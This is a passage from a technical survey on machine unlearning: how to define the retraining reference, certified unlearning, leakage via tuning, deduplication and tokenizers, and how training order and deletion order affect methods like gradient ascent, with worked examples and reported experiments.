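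A company that publishes a series of models needs the joint version of retroactivity, because answers that reveal nothing separately can reveal b together. Suppose a system answers round 5 with a random bit. In round 6 it repeats that bit if b never existed and gives the opposite bit if b did. Each answer on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both histories, but comparing them reveals whether b existed. Kaplan and colleagues also define a weaker, "marginal" version, which applies to each answer separately and would allow this.

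Now take a third history, whose only operation is adding a in round 3. It never unites with the short history because a has a different stamp, so retroactivity allows their answers to differ. But history independence for a plain set requires the memory to have the same distribution after both histories. Kaplan and colleagues call history independence the stronger notion because it also hides the order in which the surviving items arrived. It also covers everything in memory, whereas a retroactive system could keep b in its database indefinitely as long as no answer reflected it.

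Retroactivity's treatment of order suits a model trained in stages. Suppose a company trains on web text and then on medical articles, and an author has one of the articles deleted. The natural reference procedure repeats both stages without that article and keeps every other document in its original stage. History independence for a plain set would also require the result to look the same as if the company had trained on the medical articles first. Complete retraining can't meet that requirement if the order of the stages affects the weights, and experiments described later show that order can affect them. The company can still use history independence if it includes each document's stage in the contents. It can then make a claim about its stored checkpoints and data, which retroactivity doesn't cover.

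If someone deletes everything in the second of three stages, time stamps still show an empty stage between the other two, which a list recording only the order of the data would not. Many training runs lower the learning rate on a schedule, so the company must specify whether retraining starts the third stage at its original learning rate or at the second stage's.

Documents that arrive late also need a rule. Kaplan and colleagues extend their definition to let an addition carry an earlier stamp. If one company files a document under round 6 and another files it under round 8, both have the same documents today, but their revised records of rounds 6 and 7 differ. For a staged model, the stamp would determine the stage in which retraining uses the document.

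### Certified unlearning leaves the reference open

Fixing the contents still doesn't fix the reference procedure. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call U an (ε, δ)-unlearning method for a training algorithm A if there is some procedure Ā such that, for every dataset D and forget set D_f,

U(A(D), D, D_f) and Ā(D∖D_f) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

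The definition only requires Ā to exist, so Ā can be ordinary retraining or retraining followed by the unlearning procedure with nothing to forget. The second version is U(A(D_r), D_r, ∅), where D_r is the retain set. Koloskova and colleagues mainly use it because their method continues training on the retain set while limiting the size of the updates and adding random noise to the weights. Ordinary training adds no such noise, so an observer could easily tell its models from the unlearned ones. Applying the unlearning procedure to the retrained model as well removes that difference.

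Whatever reference the company chooses, its unlearned model must nearly match what the same unlearning procedure would produce from a model that never saw the forget set. This is because the same Ā must work for every D and D_f that leave the same retain set, including the case where D_f is empty. The unlearned model and U(A(D_r), D_r, ∅) are therefore both close to Ā(D_r), which makes them (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable from each other. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, these two parameters are 0.2 and about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶.

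The definition does not limit how much the procedure may damage the model, though. A method that sets every weight to zero satisfies it perfectly if the reference does the same. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports a less extreme case, in which noisy fine-tuning reduced a ten-class image classifier's accuracy from 88 percent to below 20 percent. A further 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. The certificate still holds because a retrained model would get the same treatment. An auditor should therefore ask the company to name its reference, and separately compare the unlearned model's accuracy with that of a model retrained in the ordinary way.

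Dolgova and Stich attribute part of the damage to proofs that require more than the definition does. These proofs guarantee that the unlearning procedure brings any two starting models close together within a fixed number of steps, even if one is a network with random weights. If the procedure leaves a trained model accurate, it must make the random network nearly as accurate in the same number of steps. It would therefore amount to training from scratch, so it could not be both accurate and much faster than retraining.

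One proposal is to add only enough noise to cover the likely distance between the original and the retrained weights. That distance depends on how one pairs the random choices of the two runs, for example by giving both the same seed. Dolgova and Stich treat this pairing as part of the reference. Pairing may not reduce the distance much for deep networks, since training magnifies even the tiny differences that Summers and Dinneen tested.

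### Fixing the initial weights and the shuffling order

Some observers know part of the randomness used in training, such as the initial weights when a company fine-tunes a model that anyone can download. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) adapts the definition to an observer who knows the initial weights x₀ and the order π in which training used the examples. For every x₀ and π, there must be a reference procedure Ā(x₀, π) such that, for every forget set, the unlearned model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the reference model. Both models use the same x₀ and π, so only the remaining randomness, such as noise the company adds during unlearning, can make them hard to tell apart.

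Whether an observer knows the model's initial weight can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model has a single weight, which equals its initial value after retraining without the deleted record, but is shifted by 0.1 after unlearning. If the initial weight follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the unlearned and retrained weights have almost the same distribution, and someone who sees only one of them can guess which kind it is about 52 percent of the time. Someone who also knows the initial weight can subtract it and be right every time.

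If training and unlearning use no randomness beyond x₀ and π, each produces exactly one set of weights once those are fixed. The two sets are either identical or perfectly distinguishable, so for any δ below 1 a method passes only if it is exact. If the test instead averaged over initial weights and orders, an inexact method could have a reasonably small ε. A guarantee that holds for every x₀ and π also holds on average, provided that the company draws both the same way whether or not the forget set is present.

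The reference has to depend on x₀ and π because otherwise unlearning would also have to erase their effects, which has nothing to do with deletion. The second run reuses some random choices and redraws the others, so the result lies between the two versions of the adaptive game described earlier. Cohen and colleagues say their proofs would also work for other ways of pairing the two runs' random bits, as long as each run's bits have the right distribution on their own.

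Fixing π also turns a set of examples into an ordered list, so the natural reference procedure skips the deleted examples and keeps the others in order. Shuffling the shorter list with the same seed can put the remaining examples in a different order, so the company has to store the original order or derive it from something stable, such as a hash of each record's identifier.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use this definition in their audit. It covers every x₀, including an initial model that has already learned from the forget set. In that case, a certificate for fine-tuning holds relative to a reference that starts from the same contaminated weights.

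### Deleted data can shape the reference itself

A reference procedure that never reads the forget set may still use something the company derived from it, such as contaminated initial weights. Comparing the unlearned model with retrained models will not detect this influence, because both contain it.

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They usually try several values and keep whichever works best on some of the data. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) gives an example in which this tuning breaks an unlearning guarantee. The model is an average, which the company can either use as it is or shrink to zero. The data are 999 values of −0.001 and one value of 1,000. Cross-validation, which predicts each value from the others, selects zero because the outlier badly distorts the average. After the outlier's owner has it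 deleted, cross-validation selects the plain average, −0.001, but an unlearning method that keeps the old setting still returns zero.

With n examples, the two answers differ by 1/n, while the noise meant to hide errors shrinks like 1/n². The guarantee therefore fails for large n if the reference procedure repeats the tuning. If the reference procedure keeps the old setting, the guarantee holds, but the setting is still evidence of the outlier. A choice among eight settings can carry at most three bits of information about the whole dataset, though those bits might concern one unusual person.

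Experimenters often retrain with the original settings. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), for example, reuses the original training recipe without new tuning. It is better to tune the settings on data from people who are not in the training set. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) does this with validation data from writers who appear in neither the training nor the test set. The settings then have to be chosen again only when validation data are deleted.

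For simple models, the company can feasibly repeat the choice. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to fixed image features and chose among eight penalty strengths by validation score. The best strength usually beat the next best by a single validation image, so one deletion could remove its lead. The classifiers then labelled a pool of unlabelled images and trained on those labels, some of which changed after deletions. The researchers rechecked only the choices that a deletion could have affected, and their results matched a complete rerun in all 2,400 requests, up to rounding error.

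Deduplication removes near-copies before training, so deleting one record can change which others the model learns from. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) considers a rule that excludes any record similar to an earlier one, even if the earlier one is also excluded. Suppose the records a, b and c appear in that order, b resembles a, and c resembles b but not a. The model trains only on a. If someone deletes b, which the model never trained on, c no longer has an earlier near-copy and should enter the training set. Let C be the selection rule. Retraining on C(D∖D_f) then uses a and c, while retraining on C(D)∖D_f uses only a.

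If the reference keeps the old selection, the absence of c is a trace of b, like the displacement of a record in a hash table by a deleted neighbour. On 1,001 questions from the help forum AskUbuntu, Jayraj and colleagues found that deleting an excluded record could admit another one at 13 of 51 similarity cutoffs. Repeating the selection solves the problem, but the company then has to keep excluded records in case they are needed. Under Jayraj and colleagues' rule, the company can safely discard an excluded record only if that record has more surviving near-copies ahead of it than there are deletions still to come. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that a single collected example can change several examples in the deduplicated set, so a privacy proof for the training step alone doesn't help.

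Tokenizers are harder to redo. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads, and the common kind builds its vocabulary from strings that appear often in a body of text. An otherwise rare string may become a token only because one website used it often. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced attacks that use such tokens to infer which datasets a tokenizer was trained on, and found distinctive tokens in commercial tokenizers, including one of OpenAI's.

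Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on these attacks using data from 4,133 websites. Given one website that the tokenizer had been trained on and one that it hadn't, their attack ranked the first higher 87.5 percent of the time with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing the tokens that revealed the training websites afterwards reduced this to 54.8 percent for an attacker unaware of the removal. An attacker who looked for the unusual fragments that the removal left behind still reached 69.4 percent.

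Rebuilding the tokenizer in the reference procedure may change how all the text is split into tokens, and a small adjustment of the old weights is then unlikely to match the retrained model. Companies will therefore usually keep the old tokenizer, which leaves any traces of the deleted text in its vocabulary. The risk is greater for whole websites than for individuals, since one person's record will seldom make a string frequent enough to become a token. Training the tokenizer only on text that nobody can ask to have deleted avoids the problem.

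Synthetic data can carry the content of a deleted record. Suppose a company uses one model to generate practice questions from a patient's blog, then trains a second model on those questions. If the forget set includes only the blog, the remaining data still includes the questions, and retraining the second model on it teaches the same facts again. Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predicted probabilities, has the same effect. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) handles deletions from the teacher's data by retraining part of the student as well. A complete reference procedure has to regenerate the synthetic data with a model that had no access to the forget set. Otherwise the reference model may repeat the deleted facts, and an unlearned model that also repeats them would pass the test.

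Finally, other people's deletion requests may depend on the deleted data. *Counterfactual Certification* compares the case where a person's records were in the training set with the case where they never were, and keeps everyone's requests fixed. This is practical because nobody can know which requests people would have made otherwise. But *Forget Unlearning* shows that when people choose deletions after seeing published models, the surviving records can depend on a deleted one, so even complete retraining doesn't guarantee the deleted record's privacy.

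### Two reference procedures written out

Suppose a hospital uses a small classifier to sort patients' letters into urgent and routine. A public language model, which the hospital never changes, turns each letter into a list of numbers φ, and y is the letter's correct label. The contents are a set of labelled letters. A hash of the patient's identifier assigns each patient to the training or the validation part, so deleting one patient's letters never moves another patient to the other part. The reference procedure follows.

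1. Remove the patient's letters from both parts.
2. From the remaining training letters, compute the sums G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ.
3. For each of eight penalty strengths λ, compute the weights W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Keep the W with the best validation score, and choose the smallest λ in a tie.

This procedure uses no random numbers, and the order of the letters affects only rounding, so the auditor can compare weights directly. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would be realistic, since a similar model in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments stayed within 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of retraining after 1,000 successive deletions. The claim does not cover the public language model, which may have learned from the same patient's blog. Covering every weight would require features that are not learned from data, which can make the model much less accurate. In the same experiments, hand-designed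 image features gave 49 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for features from a pretrained network.

Now suppose a company trains a medical chatbot in three stages, first on web text D₁, then on medical articles D₂, and finally on conversations that pair users' questions Q with answers from the stage-two model. The contents are the sequence (D₁, D₂, Q), with each part unordered. The company built its tokenizer from public-domain books and tuned its hyperparameters on separate data, so the reference keeps both. The forget set F must list every copy of the deleted documents in every stage. Given F, the reference continues as follows.

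1. Delete F from the raw collections and deduplicate each of them again.
2. Draw new initial weights and train on the remaining D₁ in a newly shuffled order.
3. Continue on the remaining D₂, again with a new shuffle.
4. Have the resulting model write new answers to the remaining questions.
5. Train on these conversations to get the final model.

Each stage makes the same number of passes over its data as before, so a stage with fewer documents takes fewer steps. The learning rate follows the original schedule, compressed to the new number of steps. If the company wants its claim to hold against someone who knows the initial weights and the shuffles, step 2 reuses those weights, and each stage keeps the remaining documents in their original order. If the company's unlearning method adds noise, the reference ends by applying that method with an empty forget set, and the company reports the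 accuracy with and without this last step.

Writing new answers after every request may be too expensive. In that case, the company can keep the old answers as part of the contents, but it has to say so, because a deleted article may still influence the chatbot through any answer the original model wrote after reading it.

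## When the order of training changes the result of unlearning

Once a company has named its reference procedure, the auditor can ask whether the company's unlearning method can get from the trained model to the result of that procedure. Many methods for large language models use only the final weights and gradients computed on the forget set, because going back over the rest of the training data would take too much compute. These methods, known as local unlearning, don't use any information about when the model trained on the forgotten examples, even though the right correction can depend on that timing.

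### Three paths to one target

The single-weight model from earlier starts at w = 0 and updates on each example x by w ← w + 0.5(x − w). The retained examples are 1 and 3, in that order. Training on them alone takes w to 0.5 and then to 1.75. The company also trained on 9, whose owner now wants it deleted. Unlearning should therefore give w = 1.75, regardless of where 9 came in the order.

The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which reverses the direction of the training update. Here one step on 9 is w ← w − 0.5(9 − w).

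| Position of 9 | Weight after training | Reduction needed | Reduction from one ascent step | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.875 | 1.125 | 3.0625 | −0.1875 |
| Second | 3.875 | 2.125 | 2.5625 | 1.3125 |
| Third | 5.375 | 3.625 | 1.8125 | 3.5625 |

All three results miss 1.75, and the gap between the highest and lowest weights grows from 2.5 to 3.75. Each further step would multiply the gap by 1.5 again. The model that trained on 9 last also gets the smallest step although it needs the largest correction, because an ascent step is proportional to the distance between w and 9, and that model is the closest to 9.

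The right correction depends on v, the weight just before training on 9, and k, the number of examples that came afterwards. Training on 9 moved the weight by (9 − v)/2, and each later example halved that effect, so the company should subtract (9 − v)/2^(k+1). If 9 came last, the company can work out v from the finished weight w, since v = 2w − 9 = 1.75. Otherwise it needs the retained examples or something it saved during training.

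A better local rule would not solve this. Suppose another company trained on 1, −3 and 9, in that order. Its weight went to 0.5, then −1.25, then 3.875, which is also the finished weight of the company that trained on 1, 9 and 3. If both must delete 9, the company left with 1 and −3 should end at −1.25, and the company left with 1 and 3 should end at 1.75. Any rule that uses only the finished weight and the forget set gives both companies the same answer, or the same distribution of answers if the rule is random.

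### Why gradient ascent drives models apart

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that the order of training changes the result of unlearning by gradient ascent in overparameterized linear regression, where the model has more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data equally well, and the order of training influences which one the model ends up with.

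Training has two stages, on datasets A and B. Each stage finds the weights θ that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

The rows of X are the stage's examples, y contains their correct values, θ_prev contains the weights from the previous stage, and μ controls how strongly the new weights are kept close to θ_prev. Training on A and then B gives θ_AB, and the opposite order gives θ_BA. The company then runs gradient ascent on both models with step size η, using the same forget set of k examples, X_U, with values y_U.

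Let d(t) be the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on m test examples after t ascent steps. The theorem is that, from some step t₀ onwards,

d(t) ≥ (σ²·‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t).

Here Δ₀ = θ_AB − θ_BA is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. The matrix P projects Δ₀ onto the directions spanned by the forget examples, which are the only directions in which ascent on those examples can move the weights. The number σ is the smallest effect that a weight change of length 1 in those directions has on the test predictions. The growth rate ρ is positive and depends on the step size, the forget set and Δ₀.

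1. An ascent step replaces θ with θ + (2η/k)·X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U). Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y_U, so the difference in weights becomes (I + M) times what it was, where M = (2η/k)·X_UᵀX_U. After t steps it is (I + M)^t Δ₀.
2. The part of Δ₀ outside the forget directions never changes, because M sends it to zero.
3. Inside those directions, M has k positive eigenvalues. The component of Δ₀ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows by a factor of 1 + λ at every step. Let ρ be the average eigenvalue, weighted by the squares of these components. Jensen's inequality then shows that the whole projected difference has length at least (1 + ρ)^t·‖PΔ₀‖.
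4. The test predictions therefore differ by at least σ times this length, minus a constant that comes from the unchanging part. From step t₀ onwards the constant is at most half of the growing term. Squaring what remains and dividing by m gives the bound.
5. If the data come from continuous distributions, PΔ₀ is nonzero with probability one. So is σ, as long as there are at least as many test examples as forget examples.

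Yu and colleagues count a model as retrain equivalent if the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the retrained model is at most ε. If two models both meet this condition for the same retrained model, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most 4ε. Once that difference, d(t), exceeds 4ε, at least one of the two models is not retrain equivalent.

In this proof, the training order matters only because it makes Δ₀ different from zero. The forget set need not have been part of the training data. The same argument applies to two models that differ only in their random seeds, so gradient ascent can also widen the ordinary spread between training runs. In the one-weight model, 1 + ρ is 1.5, the factor by which each step widened the gap.

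### One stage in four positions

Squared error has no maximum, so gradient ascent ruins a linear model if it runs long enough, and a company would stop well before that. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether language models diverge within the first few steps. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with about 1, 8 and 13 billion weights, and two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 14 billion. Each went through four stages:

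- 4,000 examples of following instructions
- 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, from a dataset called TOFU
- 8,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, from a dataset called GSM8K
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, which served as the forget set

The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. This gave 20 fine-tuned models. The researchers applied three local methods to each: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO pushes less strongly against a forgotten answer as the answer becomes less likely than it was before unlearning. SimNPO drops the comparison with the earlier model.

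The forget score is how much the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it falls after one pass over the forget set. These scores are for gradient ascent.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.893 | 14.851 | 0.475 | 5.330 | 0.119 |
| Second | 5.341 | 7.203 | 0.330 | 10.082 | 1.368 |
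| Third | 6.346 | 8.217 | 0.621 | 8.143 | 2.704 |
| Last | 0.178 | 2.920 | 0.146 | 0.547 | −0.855 |

For Llama 1B, a score of 7.893 means that the probability fell by a factor of about 2,700 (geometric mean), while a score of 0.178 means that it fell by a factor of only 1.2. In the Qwen 14B model that had learned the refusals last, unlearning made them more likely.

Unlearning is slowest when it comes straight after the model has learned the forget set, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They report one exception, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO. Their results contain another, Qwen 14B with SimNPO, where the score was 0.991 for the last position but 0.24 for the first and 0.64 for the second. The effect therefore appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. It also appeared with a different learning-rate schedule. When they varied the learning rate, it appeared at every rate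 for Qwen 1.5B but only at the higher rates for a Llama model.

A likely explanation is that a model fits the forget set best just after training on it, especially as the learning rate falls towards the end of the stage. The one-weight model behaves the same way, since its ascent step is smallest when 9 came last. But the starting fit can't be the whole explanation. For both Llama 1B and Llama 8B, two fine-tuned versions that began with nearly identical predictions on the forgotten and retained prompts still diverged during unlearning.

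The side effects of unlearning also depended on the order of training. Under gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K differed between positions by 24 percentage points for Llama 13B, 28 for Qwen 14B and 57 for Qwen 1.5B. Models that forgot more slowly often lost less of their other knowledge. However, at a high learning rate, the Qwen 1.5B model that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly and also lost the most knowledge that it was meant to keep.

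A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also suppresses another. The researchers took 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal R and two differently worded compliant answers, C and U. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the three kinds of answer in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove U. In the two orders that began with U, C became less likely along with U, and both ended up less likely than R. In the other four, only U became unlikely, which the researchers call superficial forgetting. The experiment used one model and a very small dataset, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

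### Whether the paths share a target

A difference between two unlearned models is evidence of failure only if both should match the same reference. They should in the main language-model experiments, because the three retained stages have the same order in every run, and the optimizer and learning-rate schedule restart at each stage. Retraining without the refusals is therefore the same three-stage process wherever the refusals originally appeared, even if the reference procedure preserves the order of the stages.

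The theorem's two models differ in the order of A and B, so a reference that preserves order would give each its own target. In the model with one weight, training on 3 and then 1 gives 1.25, while the reverse order gives 1.75, so two unlearned models that differ by 0.5 could both be correct. The theorem's conclusion still holds in the long run, because the gap between the targets is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models grows without limit. But the bound may need more steps to rule anything out, possibly more than a company would ever run.

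In the experiment with two wordings, the order of the retained answers, R and C, also varies. However, three of the six orders have R before C, so they share a target even if the target depends on order. Forgetting was superficial in two of these and deeper in the third. The three orders with C before R split in the same way, so different targets can't explain the result.

The forget scores are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they measure how far a probability fell, not where it ended up. Models that start with different probabilities need different corrections, so their scores should differ even under perfect unlearning. The pairs of Llama models that started with nearly the same predictions are stronger evidence, because they had the same target and needed about the same correction.

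Yu and colleagues compared the paths only with one another. They did not train the three-stage reference models, and they say they did not aim to find which path ends closest to retraining. Their results therefore imply that at most one path can match a given retrained model, but do not show how far any path is from that model. Retraining also produces a distribution of models, and most of the scores come from a single run because of the cost. When they repeated the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four seeds, the confidence intervals for each path were narrow over the first few steps and then widened, as expected if ascent amplifies small differences.

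### Gradient ascent compared with actual retraining

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) used small image classifiers and, for each setting, compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models. It tested gradient ascent on the forget set, both alone and combined with ordinary training steps on the retain set (descent-ascent). Most runs either left the model close to the original or badly damaged it.

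Some runs seemed to succeed when the forget set was just ten random images. But finding them required comparing the results with retrained models before choosing the learning rate and stopping point, and a company that wants to avoid retraining would not have those models. For one other forget set, some descent-ascent runs brought the model closer to the retrained ones without breaking it. These runs used about a quarter as much compute as full retraining to remove 0.2 percent of the data.

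These methods often have the wrong aim. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on new test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the two accuracies differ by at least a with probability at most 2·exp(−2na²), where n is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, the probability of a difference of at least five percentage points is at most about 1.3 percent. A method that keeps lowering accuracy on the forget set will soon push it below that of a retrained model.

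For a simplified form of logistic regression, they derive cases in which descent-ascent starts moving the model away from the retrained one at the first step. Suppose a classifier's training set has 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples. One feature, which always points to the correct label, occurs in 90 retained and 5 forgotten examples, and those 95 examples have no other features. Let w be the feature's weight, and let each example that has the feature contribute a loss of e^(−w), with an added penalty of 0.05w² to keep the weight small. Each loss has its minimum at the following weight.

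| Procedure | Coefficient of e^(−w) in the average loss | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 95/1000 = 0.095 | 0.549 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 90/900 = 0.1 | 0.567 |
| Descent-ascent | 90/900 − 5/100 = 0.05 | 0.352 |

Deleting the 100 examples makes the feature slightly more common in the data, so retraining increases its weight. Descent-ascent subtracts the forget set's loss, which reduces the weight. Stopping early doesn't help because every step moves the weight in the wrong direction. The company would do better to leave the model unchanged.

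The order of training doesn't contribute to this failure, since the original loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any direction. Access to the retain set doesn't prevent it either. So an accurate correction may require knowing the training path, but a method must also aim to match the retrained model, not just to reach a high loss on the forget set.

### Three requirements in conflict

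Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for a model trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: locality, retrain equivalence, and path-independence. Path-independence here means that the method works without information about the model's training history.

Yu and colleagues' theorem covers only gradient ascent, and their experiments cover three methods, so this conclusion goes beyond what they directly establish. The example of the two companies with a finished weight of 3.875 shows that the conflict arises for any local rule that has to work for every possible training history. A local rule might still work for a particular model. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or obtain a certificate through stronger access to the model or data.

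If the company gives up locality, it can continue training on the retain set or retrain completely. Yu and colleagues object that the amount of retained data needed usually grows with the variety of the data. If the company gives up retrain equivalence, it has to justify its deletions by some other standard, such as whether the model still produces the forgotten text. The remaining option is to record the training path. In the model with one weight, that record must include both the fact that 9 came second and v, the weight just before training on 9.

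Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, show how much such a record can achieve. They consider a model that learns a series of tasks, each of which stays near the previous weights through a penalty of strength λ. The reference procedure trains on the remaining tasks in their original order. For each task i, the company stores Δ_i, the weights before the task minus the weights after it, and H_i, an estimate of the curvature of the loss (its Hessian). For a first request to delete task s, the correction to the current weights is

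(H_t + λI)⁻¹λ · … · (H_{s+1} + λI)⁻¹λ · Δ_s,

with one factor for each later task that remains.

The one-weight model is a special case where every factor is 1/2. If 9 came second, the stored difference is 0.5 − 4.75 = −4.25. One later example halves it to −2.125, and adding this to 3.875 gives exactly 1.75. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the correction is only approximate. The company adds enough noise to the published model to cover a proven bound on the remaining error.

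Hu and colleagues tested this on 30 image-classification tasks, using a fixed pretrained network with a trainable part of about 420,000 weights. The corrected weights ended at a distance of 0.0087 from the retrained weights, compared with 0.0835 when the company relied on later tasks alone to remove the influence of the deleted ones. The whole process took 269 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining, but used about six times as much memory. A less demanding curvature estimate brought memory use close to that of retraining, with an error of 0.0094. Like the version of *Descent-to-Delete* with secret state, the basic method certifies only the published model, but a stronger version also covers the internal weights.

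Whether recent data are hard to remove depends on the method. They are hard to remove with gradient ascent, and also a problem for methods that rely on later training to remove their influence, because Hu and colleagues' bound on a deleted task's remaining influence is largest for recent tasks (if the loss is locally convex). But with a record of training, recent data are the easiest to remove, because fewer later steps depend on them. *Form and Function* (2026) reaches this conclusion for optimizers that remember information from recent steps, and finds that deleting older data takes more intervention. Clearing the affected entries from the optimizer's memory was not enough, because their influence had already spread further. Replaying a window of training steps gave the lowest error among the methods a company could use.

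### The order of deletion requests

Deleting Alice's data and then Bob's leaves the same data as deleting Bob's and then Alice's, so history independence requires both orders to give the same distribution of models. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) separates this question from the order of training by keeping the trained model fixed and varying only the later deletions. An auditor can run such a test without retraining, because if two orders of deletion give different distributions, at most one can match the reference.

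Hu and colleagues compared two schedules that deleted the same tasks. The first limited each request to tasks learned since the previous deletion, while the second also allowed requests to delete earlier tasks. With their more detailed curvature estimate, the final error was about twice as large under the second schedule. Their method includes a correction for requests to delete earlier tasks, and the added noise must be large enough to mask the remaining error.

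In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) found much larger effects in a method that erases facts from language models. The method uses a few sentences to estimate which part of the weights carries a fact, then removes that part. Kwon and colleagues, who designed it, had suggested that the order of several edits would not affect the result. Schessl tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights, recalculating each edit from the current model, as a company would if erasure requests arrived over time.

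Erasing facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in opposite orders gave models that differed by 81 to 100 percent of the size of the edits. For the Eiffel Tower and the Python programming language, which have less in common, the difference was 47 to 68 percent. In one model, an unrelated fact about the Colosseum survived the two Paris edits in one order, with a loss of 0.85, but not in the other, with a loss of 6.50.

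Erased facts also partly returned. In the smallest model, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after its erasure. It then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 as Schessl erased facts about the Colosseum and insulin. A model that passes a deletion test may therefore need another test after every later edit. The procedure contains no randomness, so the differences between orders can't be chance variation between runs. But the experiments cover only six facts and one edit strength, and they concern facts, not the influence of particular training examples.

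The size of the order effect varies between methods. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) tested five orders of the same 30 deletions on the image generator Stable Diffusion. An existing method called SISS succeeded on 74.7 percent of the targets on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points between orders. The paper's new method averaged 90.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Testing only one order could therefore give misleading results for some methods.

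### Traces of training order in finished models

If the correction depends on the path and the company has kept no record of it, the company might try to recover the path from the model. Language models contain traces of their training order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on six datasets in turn, each about different people under invented names. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The classifier was then tested on names it had not seen before, and it classified them as coming from the first or the last stage with about 90 percent accuracy.

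The researchers then trained the model for another 30 passes on all six datasets mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A company therefore can't assume that some extra training on shuffled data will remove the traces of the order in which a model was trained. These traces were much weaker for individual examples. When every name appeared in both of two stages but with different questions, classifiers identified a question's stage only about 60 percent of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

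*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for traces of the original training run's order in a model. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing shows through.) The test measures the probability a model assigns to each of many training examples and correlates it with the examples' positions in the run. If the developer shuffled the data and the model has no connection to that run, any correlation is due to chance, so the test gives an exact p-value.

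The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they were clear over enough examples. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the public Pythia and OLMo models. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model. Its developers describe it as trained on a deduplicated dataset, but it matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

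These traces alone do not violate weak history independence, because in a shuffled run the training order is one of the reference procedure's random choices. The company also cannot use the test to discover an unknown training order, because the tester must already have the training examples and their order. An auditor could use the test to check a claimed order across a large sample, but not to determine when the model was trained on a single document.

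Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, explain one reason why it is hard to tell when in training a model saw a document. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for an OLMo model with 1 billion weights, inserting thousands of documents at known points, and compared the result with the original run at regular checkpoints. Training on documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates raised the log probability of those documents by up to 0.0843 per token, and at most 21 percent of this effect remained at the end. For documents inserted after update 20,000, the peak was 0.0217, but 82 percent of it remained. Multiplying the peak by the fraction that remained gives about 0.018 in both cases. The falling learning rate almost exactly offset the forgetting, so the finished model showed nearly the same effect wherever in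 training a document was inserted. Banaei and colleagues warn that other learning-rate schedules would not produce this balance.

The same cancellation can occur in the model with one weight if, instead of always moving halfway, the weight moves all the way to the first example, half of the way to the second and a third of the way to the third. The weight is then always the average of the examples so far, so training on 1, 3 and 9 gives 4.33 in any order, and the target without 9 is 2. One ascent step on 9 with a step size of 1/2 takes the weight from 4.33 to exactly 2. The company needs to know only how many examples there were to choose that step size.

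## Unlearning methods that match retraining by design

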